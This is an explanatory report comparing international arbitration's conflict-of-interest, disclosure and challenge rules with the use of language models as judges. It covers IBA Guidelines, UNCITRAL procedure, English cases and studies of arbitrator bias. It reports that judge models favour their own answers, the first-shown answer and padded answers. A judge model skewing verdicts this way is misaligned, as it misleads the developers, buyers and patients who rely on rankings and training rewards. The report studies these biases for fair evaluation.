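# Applying arbitration's conflict-of-interest and disclosure rules to language models that act as judges

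## What judge models do, and what it means for a judge to be impartial

A judge model is a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that someone uses to score, rank or decide between answers or claims. The candidate is the answer being judged or the model that wrote it. The operator picks the judge model and runs the evaluation, and a model's developer is the company or group that trained it. One company can hold several of these roles, for example when it has its newest model grade that model's own answers against a competitor's. Experiments have found that many judge models rate their own answers higher than other judges do.

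International arbitration has dealt with a similar worry about human arbitrators for decades. In arbitration, the two sides of a dispute take their case to private individuals instead of a court. Arbitration has graded lists of conflicts of interest, duties to disclose them, and a procedure called a challenge, which lets a party ask for an arbitrator's removal. How much of this could apply to a judge model depends on what judge models do and whom their verdicts affect.

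### Formats

The operator sends the judge model a prompt with instructions, the question and at least one answer. The model returns a verdict, often with reasons. In the simplest format, it scores a single answer, say 7 out of 10. It can also choose between two answers or declare a tie. A third format is to grade with a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, sometimes with an official answer alongside.

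*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described the trade-off between scoring answers one at a time and comparing them in pairs. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates (45 pairings for ten models, 4,950 for a hundred), while single scores are more likely to shift when the operator changes the judge model. In medicine, at least, single scores are more common. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found them in 42 of 49 studies and pairs in 7.

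Zheng and colleagues give an example of a judge model choosing between two answers. Two models had answered a multiple-choice question about what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, and were then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. The first model repeated three times that the money supply would grow. The second wrote a paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment. The researchers gave GPT-4 both conversations and asked which assistant had answered better. GPT-4 criticised the first answer as repetitive and called the second "more helpful, relevant, and detailed". It also called the second answer accurate, although that answer had the effect on interest rates backwards (bond purchases push rates down).

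*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate prompt with a rubric. The prompt casts the judge model as "an expert US physician" and gives it eight answers to the same clinical question, in random order and without the names of the models that wrote them. The judge model scores each answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, then ranks all eight from best to worst. The ranking does not have to follow the scores.

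The contents of an operator's prompt can matter more than the choice of judge model. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six cheap model configurations grade answers to 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and the choice of judge model explained 0.2%. Lin then removed parts of the rubric for twelve of the questions. When the judges had the official answer but not the detailed criteria, they agreed as well as before, at 0.888 on a scale from 0 (the score depends entirely on who graded) to 1 (the judges are interchangeable). Without the official answer, agreement fell to 0.628 and scores went up. An answer key therefore seems to leave little room for a judge model's own bias, but operators mostly use judge models when they have no key. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational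 planning, describes model-based grading as now standard where reference answers do not exist.

### Why operators use them, and how often

People use language models as judges because of cost and scale. Zheng and colleagues, who coined the term "LLM-as-a-judge" in 2023, wanted to know which chatbots people preferred, but human ratings were slow and expensive. They found that GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched each other. The models in that study are now outdated, but human grading is still slow and expensive. In the single-question part of their experiment, Ansari and colleagues had eight judge models grade eight answers to each of 620 questions, for a total of 39,680 grades. At five minutes per grade, physicians would have needed roughly 3,300 hours.

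The use of language models as judges has spread quickly. Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, mapped 14,767 papers that introduced or updated a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. Language models did at least some of the scoring in 40.3% of those from January to August 2026, up from 25.8% in the same months of 2024. Human judging fell from 9.8% to 4.7%. Wang had a language model read and label the papers, and checked by hand only whether they belonged in the collection, so the exact percentages may be off, but a 5% error in the labels would not erase the rise. The figures cover only published benchmarks, so they are weak evidence of what companies do internally.

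### Who stands to win or lose

Arbitration rules depend on an arbitrator's relationships with "a party". Applying them to a judge model requires deciding who the parties to its verdict would be, which varies with how the model is used.

Judge models are most commonly used to rank models. In the healthcare review, 37 of the 49 studies used them for evaluation and benchmarking. The obvious parties are the developers whose models compete. Buyers who rely on the ranking also have a stake, as do people who never see it. Ansari and colleagues warn that a biased judge could harm patients by favouring an unsafe medical model and swaying a hospital's choice. If the judge model's own developer has a model in the ranking, that developer is competing in a ranking produced by its own judge.

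Judge models also help to train other models. The model in training writes several answers, the judge model scores them, and the training process makes high-scoring answers more likely. Alternatively, the operator keeps only the examples that the judge model rates well. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, mention this use as a source of rewards, and *FairJudge* (2026) lists "preference-based alignment", which means training on verdicts about which answer is better. This use involves no opposing party. A skewed judge first harms the developer of the trained model, then its users, who will probably never learn that a judge model was involved. Rivals are affected later, when the trained model enters a ranking that uses the same judge model or a related one.

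Deciding disputes is the newest use of judge models, and the one where the parties are easiest to identify. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large US provider of arbitration, opened an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes that rest on documents alone. Both sides must opt in. They check the system's summary of their submissions, and a human arbitrator then reviews the outcome, revises it if necessary, and issues the award (American Arbitration Association, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) called it the first tool from a major arbitral institution that generates awards, and reported that the AAA had trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards. The AAA's *Understanding the AAA AI Arbitrator* (2025) gives early results of 20–25% faster resolution and savings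 of at least 35%, though these figures come from the AAA, which sells the service.

When a model decides a case between a claimant and a respondent, the choice of model can favour one of them before any dispute exists. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* reports a test in which two models decided the same 99 consumer claims against a cryptocurrency exchange, and one found for the consumer more than four times as often as the other. In it, Federico Ast, William George and Robert Dean point out that a company aware of such a pattern has a strong incentive to write the model more likely to rule in its favour into its contracts. That incentive is real, although all three have a commercial interest in the subject because they hold posts at Kleros, a platform that resolves disputes with crowdsourced jurors.

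### Impartiality, independence and plain error

Impartiality means deciding on the merits, without leaning towards a party. Independence means having no relationship with a party that could influence the decision. Either can exist without the other, though people often use the words as a pair. A retired engineer who has never met either side of a building dispute, but is convinced that all contractors pad their bills, is independent but not impartial. An arbitrator whose brother works for the claimant is not independent, but may still weigh the evidence fairly.

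A link between a judge model and a candidate need not produce a noticeable bias. In *MA-Bench*, judge models from two other providers regraded the candidates' work, and the paper reports no self-preference beyond 0.03. A judge model with no link to a candidate may still favour it because the candidate's prose resembles text that is predictable to the judge. Ansari and colleagues cite earlier evidence of such a preference.

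Independence matters in arbitration largely because nobody can observe an arbitrator's partiality directly, whereas outsiders can check for a family tie or a business relationship. English law still treats such ties as secondary. *Halliburton v Chubb* (2018), a commentary on a Court of Appeal decision, explains that a court may remove an arbitrator over justifiable doubts about impartiality, but a lack of independence that does not amount to partiality is not a separate ground. The position is nearly reversed for judge models. An operator can run the same model thousands of times and measure which way it leans, while perhaps only the developer knows its ties, such as whose output went into its training data.

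Some biases favour an answer's position or length rather than a party. Zheng and colleagues showed judge models pairs of very similar answers, then swapped the order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases. Claude-v1 did so in 24%, and in 75% it favoured whichever answer came first. To test for a preference for length, the researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding any information, and pasted the reworded list in front of the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. These were hard tests of models that are now obsolete, but order was still a concern in 2026, when Ansari and colleagues shuffled the answers and subtracted an estimated position effect from every rank.

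Ye and colleagues include position, length and self-preference, a judge's favouring of its own answers, in a list of twelve biases. Grouping them is sensible for someone who wants a reliable judge model, but it mixes two problems for someone writing conflict rules. A preference for the first answer hurts whichever candidate comes second, and the operator can cancel it by running each comparison in both orders and counting a win only when the verdicts agree. Changing the order does not remove self-preference, because the judge favours its own answer in either position.

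A preference for length falls between the two. A judge model that prefers long answers isn't favoring a particular developer, but it does reward developers whose models are wordy, and a developer who knows about the preference can train for it. Longer answers can also score higher without the judge favoring length itself. In Lin's data, longer answers to the same question got higher scores, with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7, but a comparison across the models that wrote them showed no advantage for length itself.

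Courts that review arbitration draw a similar line between a wrong decision and a defective way of reaching it. In *ARIHQ v CCSMTL* (2026), a provider of adult care challenged an award in the Superior Court of Quebec. The award relied on nonexistent legal doctrine and case law, which suggested that the arbitrator had drafted it with AI. Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* reports that the court held that an arbitrator's error of law is not grounds for annulment, but set the award aside because of the reliance on AI.

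### Arbitration in outline

Parties usually agree to arbitration in a contract, long before a dispute arises. The arbitrators' decision, called the award, binds them much as a court judgment would. On a tribunal of three, each side typically appoints one arbitrator, and the chair is chosen by agreement or, failing that, by an institution or a court. At least in English law, arbitrators owe both sides the same impartiality, regardless of who appointed them.

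After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil rig disaster, Halliburton, which had worked on the well, claimed on its liability insurance from Chubb, and the dispute went to arbitration. Each company picked an arbitrator, but they could not agree on a chair, so the High Court appointed Mr Rokison, whom Chubb had proposed. He later accepted another appointment from Chubb, in a related claim by the rig's owner, and did not tell Halliburton. In *Halliburton Company v Chubb Bermuda Insurance Ltd* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that he had breached a legal duty to disclose the second appointment. It still refused to remove him, because a fair-minded and informed observer would not have seen a real possibility of bias.

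By then the tribunal had long since ruled for Chubb, two to one, with Rokison in the majority. *English Justice for an American Company?* notes that Halliburton could not appeal because the insurance policy gave it no right to. Conflicts matter more in arbitration than in court because a litigant with a biased trial judge can usually appeal, while courts mostly leave an arbitrator's decision on the merits alone. A party who doubts an arbitrator therefore has to object to that person. Arbitrators also earn fees from each case and have a financial interest in getting the next appointment, which Slaughter and May's *Halliburton v Chubb* lists among the realities the observer must take into account.

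Judge models often work with even less review. The AAA's human arbitrator can correct a draft award, but a developer that loses out in a ranking usually has nobody to appeal to, and in training most verdicts go straight into the next update without anyone reading them. This lack of review makes arbitration's rules look attractive, but they were written for people with careers and clients. A judge model earns no fees or future appointments. Its ties are to its developer, its training data, its sibling models, and sometimes the answer it is grading, because it wrote that answer. The question is whether arbitration's rules can govern these ties.

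## The written rules for human arbitrators

Most of the rules are in two texts. The International Bar Association, a worldwide organisation of lawyers, publishes guidelines on what arbitrators should disclose and when they should step down. A United Nations commission has drafted a model statute, which many countries have used as the basis for their arbitration laws, including the rules for challenging arbitrators. The statute has legal force only where a country has enacted it. The guidelines have no legal force, but they contain nearly all the detail.

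A working group of 19 experts wrote the first edition of the International Bar Association's *IBA Guidelines on Conflicts of Interest in International Arbitration* in 2004. A 27-member subcommittee revised it ten years later, and more than 60 people worked on the current edition (2024). In a 2022 survey, practitioners had told the association that the Guidelines needed updates in areas such as third-party funding and social media, but not a complete overhaul.

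The Guidelines are what lawyers call soft law. As Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *IBA Publishes Updated Guidelines On Conflicts Of Interest In Arbitration* (2024) points out, they bind nobody unless the parties agree to them. They also give way to national law and the rules of the institution running the arbitration. People consult them anyway because the binding rules lack detail. A passage reprinted in WilmerHale's *IBA Arbitration Committee Publishes Commentary On The 2024 IBA Guidelines* (2024) gives the association's own view that national laws and institutional rules "often only offer limited practical guidance" on disclosure. Many of those laws allow removal for "justifiable doubts" about an arbitrator without defining the phrase.

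Part I of the IBA Guidelines contains seven General Standards. Standard 1 requires every arbitrator to be impartial and independent from appointment until the final award. Standard 2 covers when to decline or step down, Standard 3 disclosure, and Standard 4 the parties' power to accept a conflict. Standard 5 sets out who owes these duties, Standard 6 whose relationships count, and Standard 7 who has to investigate. Part II sorts example situations into red, orange and green lists. If an example is inconsistent with a Standard, the Standard prevails. Mathur (2025), in *Commentary on the IBA Guidelines on Conflict of Interest*, reports that some arbitrators had looked only at the lists when deciding what to disclose, a practice the 2024 edition is meant to stop.

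### Two tests

An arbitrator who doubts their own ability to be impartial must decline or resign (Standard 2(a)). Standard 2(b) adds an objective test based on whether a reasonable third person who knew the facts would have justifiable doubts. Under Standard 2(c), doubts are justifiable if that person would see a likelihood that the arbitrator "may be influenced by factors other than the merits", so nobody has to prove that the arbitrator is biased.

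Disclosure has a lower threshold. Under Standard 3(a), an arbitrator must disclose facts that may raise doubts "in the eyes of the parties", who may be more suspicious than a reasonable outsider. Their doubts don't have to be justifiable.

Suppose an arbitrator acted as a lawyer against the respondent two years ago in an unrelated case. The respondent may well worry that the arbitrator holds a grudge, so the arbitrator has to disclose the earlier case. A reasonable outsider would probably not infer bias from it, because lawyers often act against companies, so a challenge to the arbitrator would probably fail. *Halliburton v Chubb* had a similar outcome under English law.

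The thresholds for disclosure and removal differ because the two decisions have different consequences. The arbitrator usually knows things that the parties don't. If arbitrators disclosed only what they themselves thought a reasonable person would mind, they would control what the parties learned about their possible conflicts. Disclosing too much does little harm by comparison, at least if it doesn't lead to removal. Removal can deprive the other side of an arbitrator it chose and waste months of work. Parties use challenges to delay cases or to deprive an opponent of its preferred arbitrator, according to the introduction to the 2014 edition, reproduced in Aceris Law's *IBA Guidelines on Conflicts of Interest in International Arbitration*, a marked-up comparison of the 2014 and 2024 texts. Under Standard 3(c), a disclosure therefore implies that the arbitrator feels able to serve, and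 it creates no presumption in favour of removal.

Rosenthal, MacKinnon and colleagues (2024) note in *International Bar Association Publishes Revisions to Guidelines on Conflicts of Interest* that some scholars reject the lower threshold and want an objective test for disclosure too, because a subjective one makes the duty too broad. These scholars have a point, since a determined party can find almost anything suspicious. The association kept its subjective test but limited it with a green list of things that arbitrators don't need to disclose.

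### Disclosure and the duty to look

An arbitrator who is unsure whether to disclose something should disclose it (Standard 3(d)). The duty applies equally at every stage of the case. Some arbitrators ask the parties at the outset to waive conflicts that may come up later. The International Bar Association takes no general position on whether such waivers are valid, but an arbitrator who has one must still disclose each new conflict.

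Sometimes an arbitrator should disclose a fact but is bound to keep it confidential, for example because the arbitrator's law firm is secretly advising a party's parent company on a takeover. Standard 3(e) then requires the arbitrator to turn down the appointment or resign. The rule is awkward for any decision-maker whose background is a trade secret, including the many language models whose training data is secret.

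Under Standard 3(g), a failure to disclose is not in itself a conflict of interest, so a party who discovers an omission must still show that the undisclosed fact itself meets the objective test. National courts may be stricter. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that in English law a failure to disclose can itself give rise to justifiable doubts and expose an arbitrator to removal. That seems sensible where the omission looks deliberate, because an observer can then draw conclusions about the arbitrator as well as about the undisclosed relationship.

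Standard 7(d) requires arbitrators to make reasonable enquiries about their own conflicts, because otherwise they could escape the duty to disclose by avoiding finding out. An arbitrator who made no enquiries cannot plead ignorance. The parties have to investigate as well. Each party must report, on its own initiative, any relationship between the arbitrator and itself, other companies in its group, anyone who controls it, and anyone with a direct economic interest in the award, such as a funder who is paying for the case in return for a share of the winnings. Each party must also name its lawyers and any ties they have to the arbitrator. It makes sense to put the duty on both sides because the arbitrator's firm knows who its clients are, the party knows which companies are in its group, and a conflict may only become visible when someone compares the two lists.

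### Silence and consent

A party that doesn't object within 30 days of an arbitrator's disclosure, or of learning the facts some other way, loses the right to object on that ground (Standard 4(a)). In 2024 the International Bar Association added that a party counts as knowing whatever a reasonable enquiry would have turned up. This stops a party from holding back a suspicion until the award and objecting only if it loses. It also burdens parties with few resources, who may lack the staff to investigate an arbitrator's business ties.

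Parties cannot waive the most serious conflicts by staying silent. If a conflict is on the waivable red list, the parties, the other arbitrators and the institution must all know about it in full, and every party must expressly agree to go ahead (Standard 4(c)). If it is on the non-waivable red list, even express agreement is invalid (Standard 4(b)). An arbitrator who privately doubts their own impartiality cannot serve even if the parties consent, because Standard 2(a) makes no exception for waiver.

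### Whose relationships count

Like English law, the Guidelines make no exception for party-appointed arbitrators. A tribunal's secretaries and assistants owe the same duties (Standard 5(b)), and the tribunal is responsible for their compliance. An assistant who summarises the evidence for an arbitrator can influence the outcome, even though the assistant does not sign the award.

An arbitrator can also have a conflict through their law firm or employer, whose identity they in principle bear (Standard 6(a)). The firm's clients therefore count, at least initially, as the arbitrator's own. The 2014 edition covered only law firms. The International Bar Association added employers in 2024 because many arbitrators are engineers, accountants or company staff. Whether the firm's work for a party creates a conflict or needs to be disclosed depends on the type, timing and amount of work, how the firm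 is organised, and the arbitrator's position in it.

Standard 6 also broadens who counts as a party. A person or company that controls a party, or has a direct economic interest in the award, may count as that party. A company that the party controls may count as well. An arbitrator with no connection to the claimant can therefore have a conflict through a connection to the claimant's insurer.

### The four lists

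The association divides its red list in two, which makes four lists in all.

| List | Consequence | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Non-waivable red | The arbitrator must decline or step down, whatever the parties want | The arbitrator works for a party; sits on its board; personally advises it, with significant income to the arbitrator or their firm |
| Waivable red | The arbitrator may serve only if all parties know of the conflict and expressly agree | The arbitrator has advised a party on this very dispute; a sibling stands to gain significantly from the outcome; the arbitrator and a party's lawyer belong to the same firm |
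| Orange | The arbitrator must disclose; 30 days' silence counts as acceptance | The arbitrator was a party's lawyer in an unrelated matter in the past three years; is a close friend of a party's lawyer; has taken a public position on the case, for instance on social media |
| Green | No disclosure needed | The arbitrator once wrote an article on a legal question that comes up in the case; has a social media connection with a party; heard the same expert witness in an earlier case |

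The same kind of tie can appear on several lists, depending on its size. An arbitrator with a few shares in a large listed company does not have to disclose them when that company is a party. A material holding in a listed company is on the orange list, and any shares in a privately held one are on the waivable red list. If the holding is a significant financial interest in the party, the arbitrator cannot serve at all. No one has set a numerical threshold for "material" or "significant". The International Bar Association concedes that the borders between the lists can be thin, but argues that defining the terms further would do more harm than good.

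Many orange items cover the past three years. An arbitrator who represented a party two years ago must disclose it. If the work ended four years ago, there is no presumption either way, and the arbitrator has to judge whether the parties would still mind. Others, such as friendship or enmity with a party's lawyer, have no time limit.

An arbitrator must also disclose repeat appointments within the three-year period if there were two or more by the same party or its affiliates, or more than three by the same lawyer or law firm. A footnote makes allowances for maritime, sports and commodities arbitration, where the pool of specialists is small and parties may know that the same people are often appointed. The 2014 footnote required no disclosure where everyone should be familiar with this custom. Under the 2024 version, according to Aceris Law's comparison, disclosure "may still be desirable",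 though its scope and consequences may differ.

### Why some conflicts are beyond consent

Arbitration rests on the parties' agreement, but there are limits on whom they can agree to appoint. The International Bar Association bases these limits on the principle that nobody can be their own judge. It explains little beyond that, but an example can show the reasoning. Suppose a supplier's contracts send every dispute to its own finance director, who rules for the supplier in a dispute with a customer. Even though the customer signed the contract, the supplier, not a third person, has decided the supplier's claim, and it now holds a binding award. A customer who is content to let the supplier decide can settle on the supplier's terms without arbitration.

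The conflicts that parties may accept can also be very serious. An arbitrator who has already advised the claimant on the dispute would find it very hard to keep an open mind. But the arbitrator and the claimant are still different people, and the respondent may have reasons to accept the arbitrator anyway, such as rare expertise.

The principle fits some items on the non-waivable list better than others. An employee of a party is close to being that party. An outside lawyer who regularly advises a party's sister company is much further from being the party, but if the fees are significant, the lawyer can't serve even with everyone's consent.

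### How a challenge works

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted the model statute in 1985 and amended it in 2006. UNCITRAL lists 93 states with legislation based on or influenced by the statute, though each state is free to change the text. In the UNCITRAL (2008) version, Article 12 gives the grounds for challenging an arbitrator and Article 13 gives the procedure.

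1. The arbitrator discloses. Anyone whom a party approaches as a possible arbitrator must reveal circumstances "likely to give rise to justifiable doubts" about their impartiality or independence, and must keep doing so during the case. This is narrower than the duty in the Guidelines, so an arbitrator can satisfy the statute and still fall short of the Guidelines.
2. A party objects. It needs justifiable doubts, or proof that the arbitrator lacks a qualification the parties had agreed on. A party that helped to appoint the arbitrator can rely only on reasons it discovered afterwards. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, the objecting party has 15 days from learning of the problem, or of the tribunal's composition, to send the tribunal its reasons in writing.
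3. The arbitrator may withdraw, or the other party may agree to the challenge. Neither step concedes that the objection was right (Article 14(2)).
4. Otherwise the tribunal decides. The text does not exclude the challenged arbitrator from that decision, so a sole arbitrator rules on the challenge alone.
5. If the challenge fails, the party has 30 days to take it to a court, whose decision is final. In the meantime the tribunal can carry on, and can even issue its award.
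6. If the arbitrator goes, the parties appoint a replacement by the rules they used the first time (Article 15).

The fourth step is hard to reconcile with the principle that nobody can be their own judge. The right to go to court only partly makes up for this, because the arbitrators may issue their award before the court rules. The deadlines also differ, so a party that relies on the 30 days in the Guidelines could miss the statute's 15-day deadline.

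### An arbitrator whose firm worked for a sister company

The English High Court case *W Limited v. M SDN BHD*, decided by Knowles (2016), shows how the rules work in practice. The judgment refers to most of the companies only by letters. W and M had a contract for a project in Iraq. In April 2012, M began an arbitration, with the Canadian lawyer David Haigh as sole arbitrator. In May, he signed a statement of independence that was accurate at the time. He was a partner in a medium-sized law firm, and one of the firm's clients was Q, a company with no link to either side. In December 2012, M's parent company bought Q, so Haigh's firm was now earning substantial fees from M's sister company.

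The 2014 Guidelines made this a non-waivable conflict, because item 1.4 covered any case in which the arbitrator "or his or her firm" regularly advised a party or its affiliate for significant income.

*Disclosure.* Haigh did not disclose the link to Q. He had run his firm's conflict checks and disclosed other, immaterial ties, but the checks missed Q, apparently because of the name under which the firm had filed the acquisition. He told the court that he would have disclosed the link if he had known about it.

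W asked the High Court to set aside Haigh's two awards, made in October 2014 and March 2015. It accepted that he was not actually biased but relied heavily on item 1.4. England has its own Arbitration Act and is not on UNCITRAL's list, so W had to show a serious irregularity under that Act.

Knowles rejected the challenge "without hesitation", applying the fair-minded observer test that the Supreme Court later used in *Halliburton v Chubb*. He reasoned that Haigh in effect practised alone, using the firm for secretarial support, and that the firm's work for Q couldn't have biased him because he didn't know about it. The last argument is strong for a human arbitrator, because a client's fees can sway him only if he knows about them, but it would be much weaker for a judge model, because training can shape its verdicts even if it has no information about its origins.

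Knowles also thought that the Guidelines had put the situation on the wrong list. He wrote that it was nowhere near a case of someone judging their own cause, whereas parties were free to accept an arbitrator who had advised one of them on the dispute itself. He also saw a contradiction between Standard 2(d), under which justifiable doubts "necessarily exist" for everything on the non-waivable list, and the introduction to the lists, which made this depend on the facts of the case.

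The 2024 edition still contains both statements, but it has moved Haigh's situation to an item that the parties can waive. The comparison by Aceris Law shows that item 1.4 now applies only if the arbitrator personally does the advising, although Rosenthal and colleagues reported no substantive changes to the red list. Work by the firm alone falls under the waivable item 2.3.6, which covers a "significant commercial relationship" between the firm and a party or its affiliate.

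Under the current text, Haigh would have to disclose the link as soon as he learned of it, and could stay only if both W and M expressly agreed. W's silence would not be enough, however well publicised the takeover was. M would have its own duty to report that Haigh's firm worked for another company in its group. If neither Haigh nor M disclosed the link, W would be in roughly the same position as in 2016, having to persuade a court that the undisclosed link mattered.

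Another decision-maker might be more willing to uphold a challenge. In a dispute between the investment group Opportunity and Telecom Italia, the tribunal's chair was a partner in a firm that had represented Telecom Italia's main shareholder. The law firm CMS reports that the International Chamber of Commerce, which administered the case, upheld a challenge to her even though she had never worked for the shareholder herself.

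## Studies of human arbitrators: affiliation, disclosure and challenges

Arbitration's conflict rules are based on the assumptions that a tie to one side can sway an arbitrator, that a party who learns of the tie can protect itself, and that challenges remove arbitrators who should not serve. If the rules don't work on people, there is little reason to copy them for judge models. The evidence that ties sway arbitrators is fairly good, but the research on disclosure is less encouraging, and the statistics on challenges are hard to interpret.

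### Whether arbitrators favour the side that appointed them

Lawyers have long suspected that arbitrators lean towards the party that chose them. Records of past cases can't easily confirm this, because parties pick arbitrators whom they expect to agree with them. When a claimant's appointee votes for the claimant, the appointment may have swayed the arbitrator, or the claimant may have found someone who already held views that favoured its case. The legal scholar Sergio Puig, in the Kluwer Arbitration Blog post *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators*, calls the first an affiliation effect and the second a selection effect.

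Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, separated the two with survey experiments on professional arbitrators. Each participant read a short description of a hypothetical case and then said how the parties' arbitration costs should be split. Some were told that one of the parties had appointed them, while others were told they had a "blind" appointment, in which arbitrators don't know who chose them. Because participants were randomly assigned to these versions, the two groups should have held similar views beforehand, and any difference in their answers must come from the appointment or from chance.

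Arbitrators who thought a party had appointed them were roughly 20 percentage points more likely to make the other side bear costs, according to Puig's summary on the Kluwer Arbitration Blog, which covers 266 participants.

Decisions on costs are a sensible place to look for bias, since arbitrators often have wide discretion over them and can favour one side without making an obvious mistake. The effect would probably be smaller on a question with a clearer answer, such as whether a contract had expired. Lin's experiment with answer keys suggests the same is true of judge models.

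Because the case was hypothetical, the participants did not hear witnesses or have to persuade colleagues, either of which might have corrected a first impression. They also had no fee at stake and no hope of another appointment from the same party, so the effect could be larger in real cases. Puig adds that the experiment cannot show how individual leanings affect a whole tribunal. If both party-appointed arbitrators lean towards the side that appointed them, their leanings may cancel out and leave the decision to the chair. A judge model that works alone has no colleague to offset its leaning.

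The Guidelines don't treat appointment by a party as a conflict, but Puig and Strezhnev's experiment suggests it matters. Stronger ties, such as a large shareholding or a long-standing client, plausibly matter more, but they didn't test those.

Puig's preferred remedy would let the parties keep choosing arbitrators but hide from each arbitrator which party made the appointment. According to an abstract of his work in International Law Reporter (2016), this is a promising way to counter affiliation effects but may have important limits. A party can still select a sympathetic arbitrator, and the arbitrator may guess who made the appointment once the arguments begin. Operators do something similar when they remove the candidates' names before a judge model sees the answers, and this also fails if the text reveals its author.

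### Disclosure can make advice worse

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly all policies against conflicts of interest include disclosure. The best-known evidence that disclosure can backfire comes from an earlier paper, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, in which Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that people don't discount biased advice enough, even when they know about the adviser's conflict, and that disclosure can make the advice more biased.

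The experiment used jars of coins. One group, the estimators, saw each jar briefly from a distance and guessed how much money was in it, earning more for accurate guesses. Another group, the advisers, could examine the jar closely and sent the estimators a suggested value. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others earned more when the estimator guessed high, and only some of their estimators knew this.

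Advisers suggested about $16 on average when their interests matched the estimator's. The average rose to about $20 when they had a hidden conflict and to about $24 when the conflict was disclosed. Estimators who knew of the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so disclosure left them worse off on average.

Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is moral licence, meaning that advisers who have warned the other person feel freer to exaggerate. The second is strategic exaggeration, where advisers who expect their advice to be discounted start from a higher figure. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same three researchers, examined both mechanisms. It also found a partial remedy, as people discounted biased advice better when they saw it side by side with unbiased advice.

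In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy report another coin-jar experiment, in which advisers had reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

Disclosure has worked better in other experiments. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that the laboratory evidence conflicts and that some of it suggests feedback, sanctions and social norms soften disclosure's perverse effects. They reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain is defending his own earlier finding, but the reply is somewhat persuasive, because a doctor who takes money from a drug company may sincerely believe in the drug, and a patient who hears about the payment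 has no obvious way of knowing how far to discount the recommendation.

These experiments tested advisers, whose advice an estimator could discount before deciding. A party can't discount a binding award because the arbitrator once worked for the other side. Arbitrators disclose ties mainly so that a party can object before they decide, which makes poor discounting less of a problem and removes the strategic reason to exaggerate. Moral licence could still operate, since an arbitrator who has disclosed a tie and heard no objection might feel free to act on a bias.

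The 2005 coin-jar experiment more closely resembles a published ranking. A reader who learns that the judge model and the winning candidate come from the same company has to work out how many points to take off, and the experiment suggests that people are bad at this.

### How often challenges succeed

The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) runs one of the busiest arbitration courts in the world. In 2025, parties filed 38 challenges to arbitrators in 29 ICC cases, and the ICC accepted two (ICC, 2026). It had 1,869 cases pending at the end of the year, so challenges arose in fewer than 2% of them.

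The London Court of International Arbitration (LCIA) has similar numbers for an earlier period. Clifford Chance's *LCIA publishes third set of arbitrator challenge decisions* (2024) reports that the LCIA received 39 challenges between 2017 and 2022 and upheld two, while six ended without a formal decision. Thirty-two of the 39 challenges came under the LCIA's own rules, in 1.7% of 1,864 cases, and only one of them succeeded. The LCIA left out later decisions because they might relate to ongoing arbitrations.

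Challenges used to succeed more often at the LCIA. In an earlier batch of decisions, from a period with more than 1,600 new cases, the LCIA heard challenges in under 2% of cases and upheld a fifth of them. That is about six successful challenges at most, so the later fall in the success rate could be partly chance.

A success rate of around 5% doesn't establish that challenges are ineffective or that nearly all arbitrators are impartial, because the rate is based on complaints, and nobody knows how many arbitrators were actually biased.

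Many conflicts never reach the challenge stage. In 2025, 41% of the arbitrators whom the ICC confirmed or appointed had disclosed something beforehand, up from 31% in 2020. The ICC handles objections made before confirmation or appointment separately and does not count them among the 38 challenges. The law firm Stewarts suggests that the ICC's encouragement of disclosure may have influenced the outcomes of the challenges. The ICC also replaced 35 arbitrators in 2025 because they had resigned, and one because a challenge had succeeded. Some of the 35 may have resigned to avoid a dispute over a conflict, though others may have been ill or too busy.

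Many challenges to arbitrators are weak. According to Mondaq's *LCIA releases arbitration challenge decisions*, most of those under the LCIA's rules came from parties unhappy with procedural decisions, such as a refusal to give them more time. Kennedys suspects, in *The LCIA publishes a new batch of decisions on challenges to arbitrators*, that parties bring some challenges for strategic reasons, with little hope of winning. The one challenge that succeeded under the LCIA's rules concerned two arbitrators who had connections to a law firm, according to Weil's *Litigation Trends 2025*. The firm had helped to draft the contracts at the centre of the dispute, and the respondents alleged that it was part of a conspiracy.

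The threshold for disqualifying an arbitrator may also be too high, and the CIS Arbitration Forum (2026) attributes the low figures partly to how high it is. The threshold also varies between institutions. The International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body that handles claims by foreign investors against states, requires a "manifest" lack of the qualities an arbitrator needs. The arbitrator's own colleagues on the tribunal usually decide, and they may be reluctant to find against someone they work with. At the ICC, the institution decides instead.

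Parties also have no way to challenge some biases. If Puig and Strezhnev are right, party-appointed arbitrators as a group lean towards their appointers, but a party can't remove an arbitrator merely because the other side appointed them. And a party can't challenge an arbitrator over a tie it doesn't know about.

### What courts do about undisclosed ties

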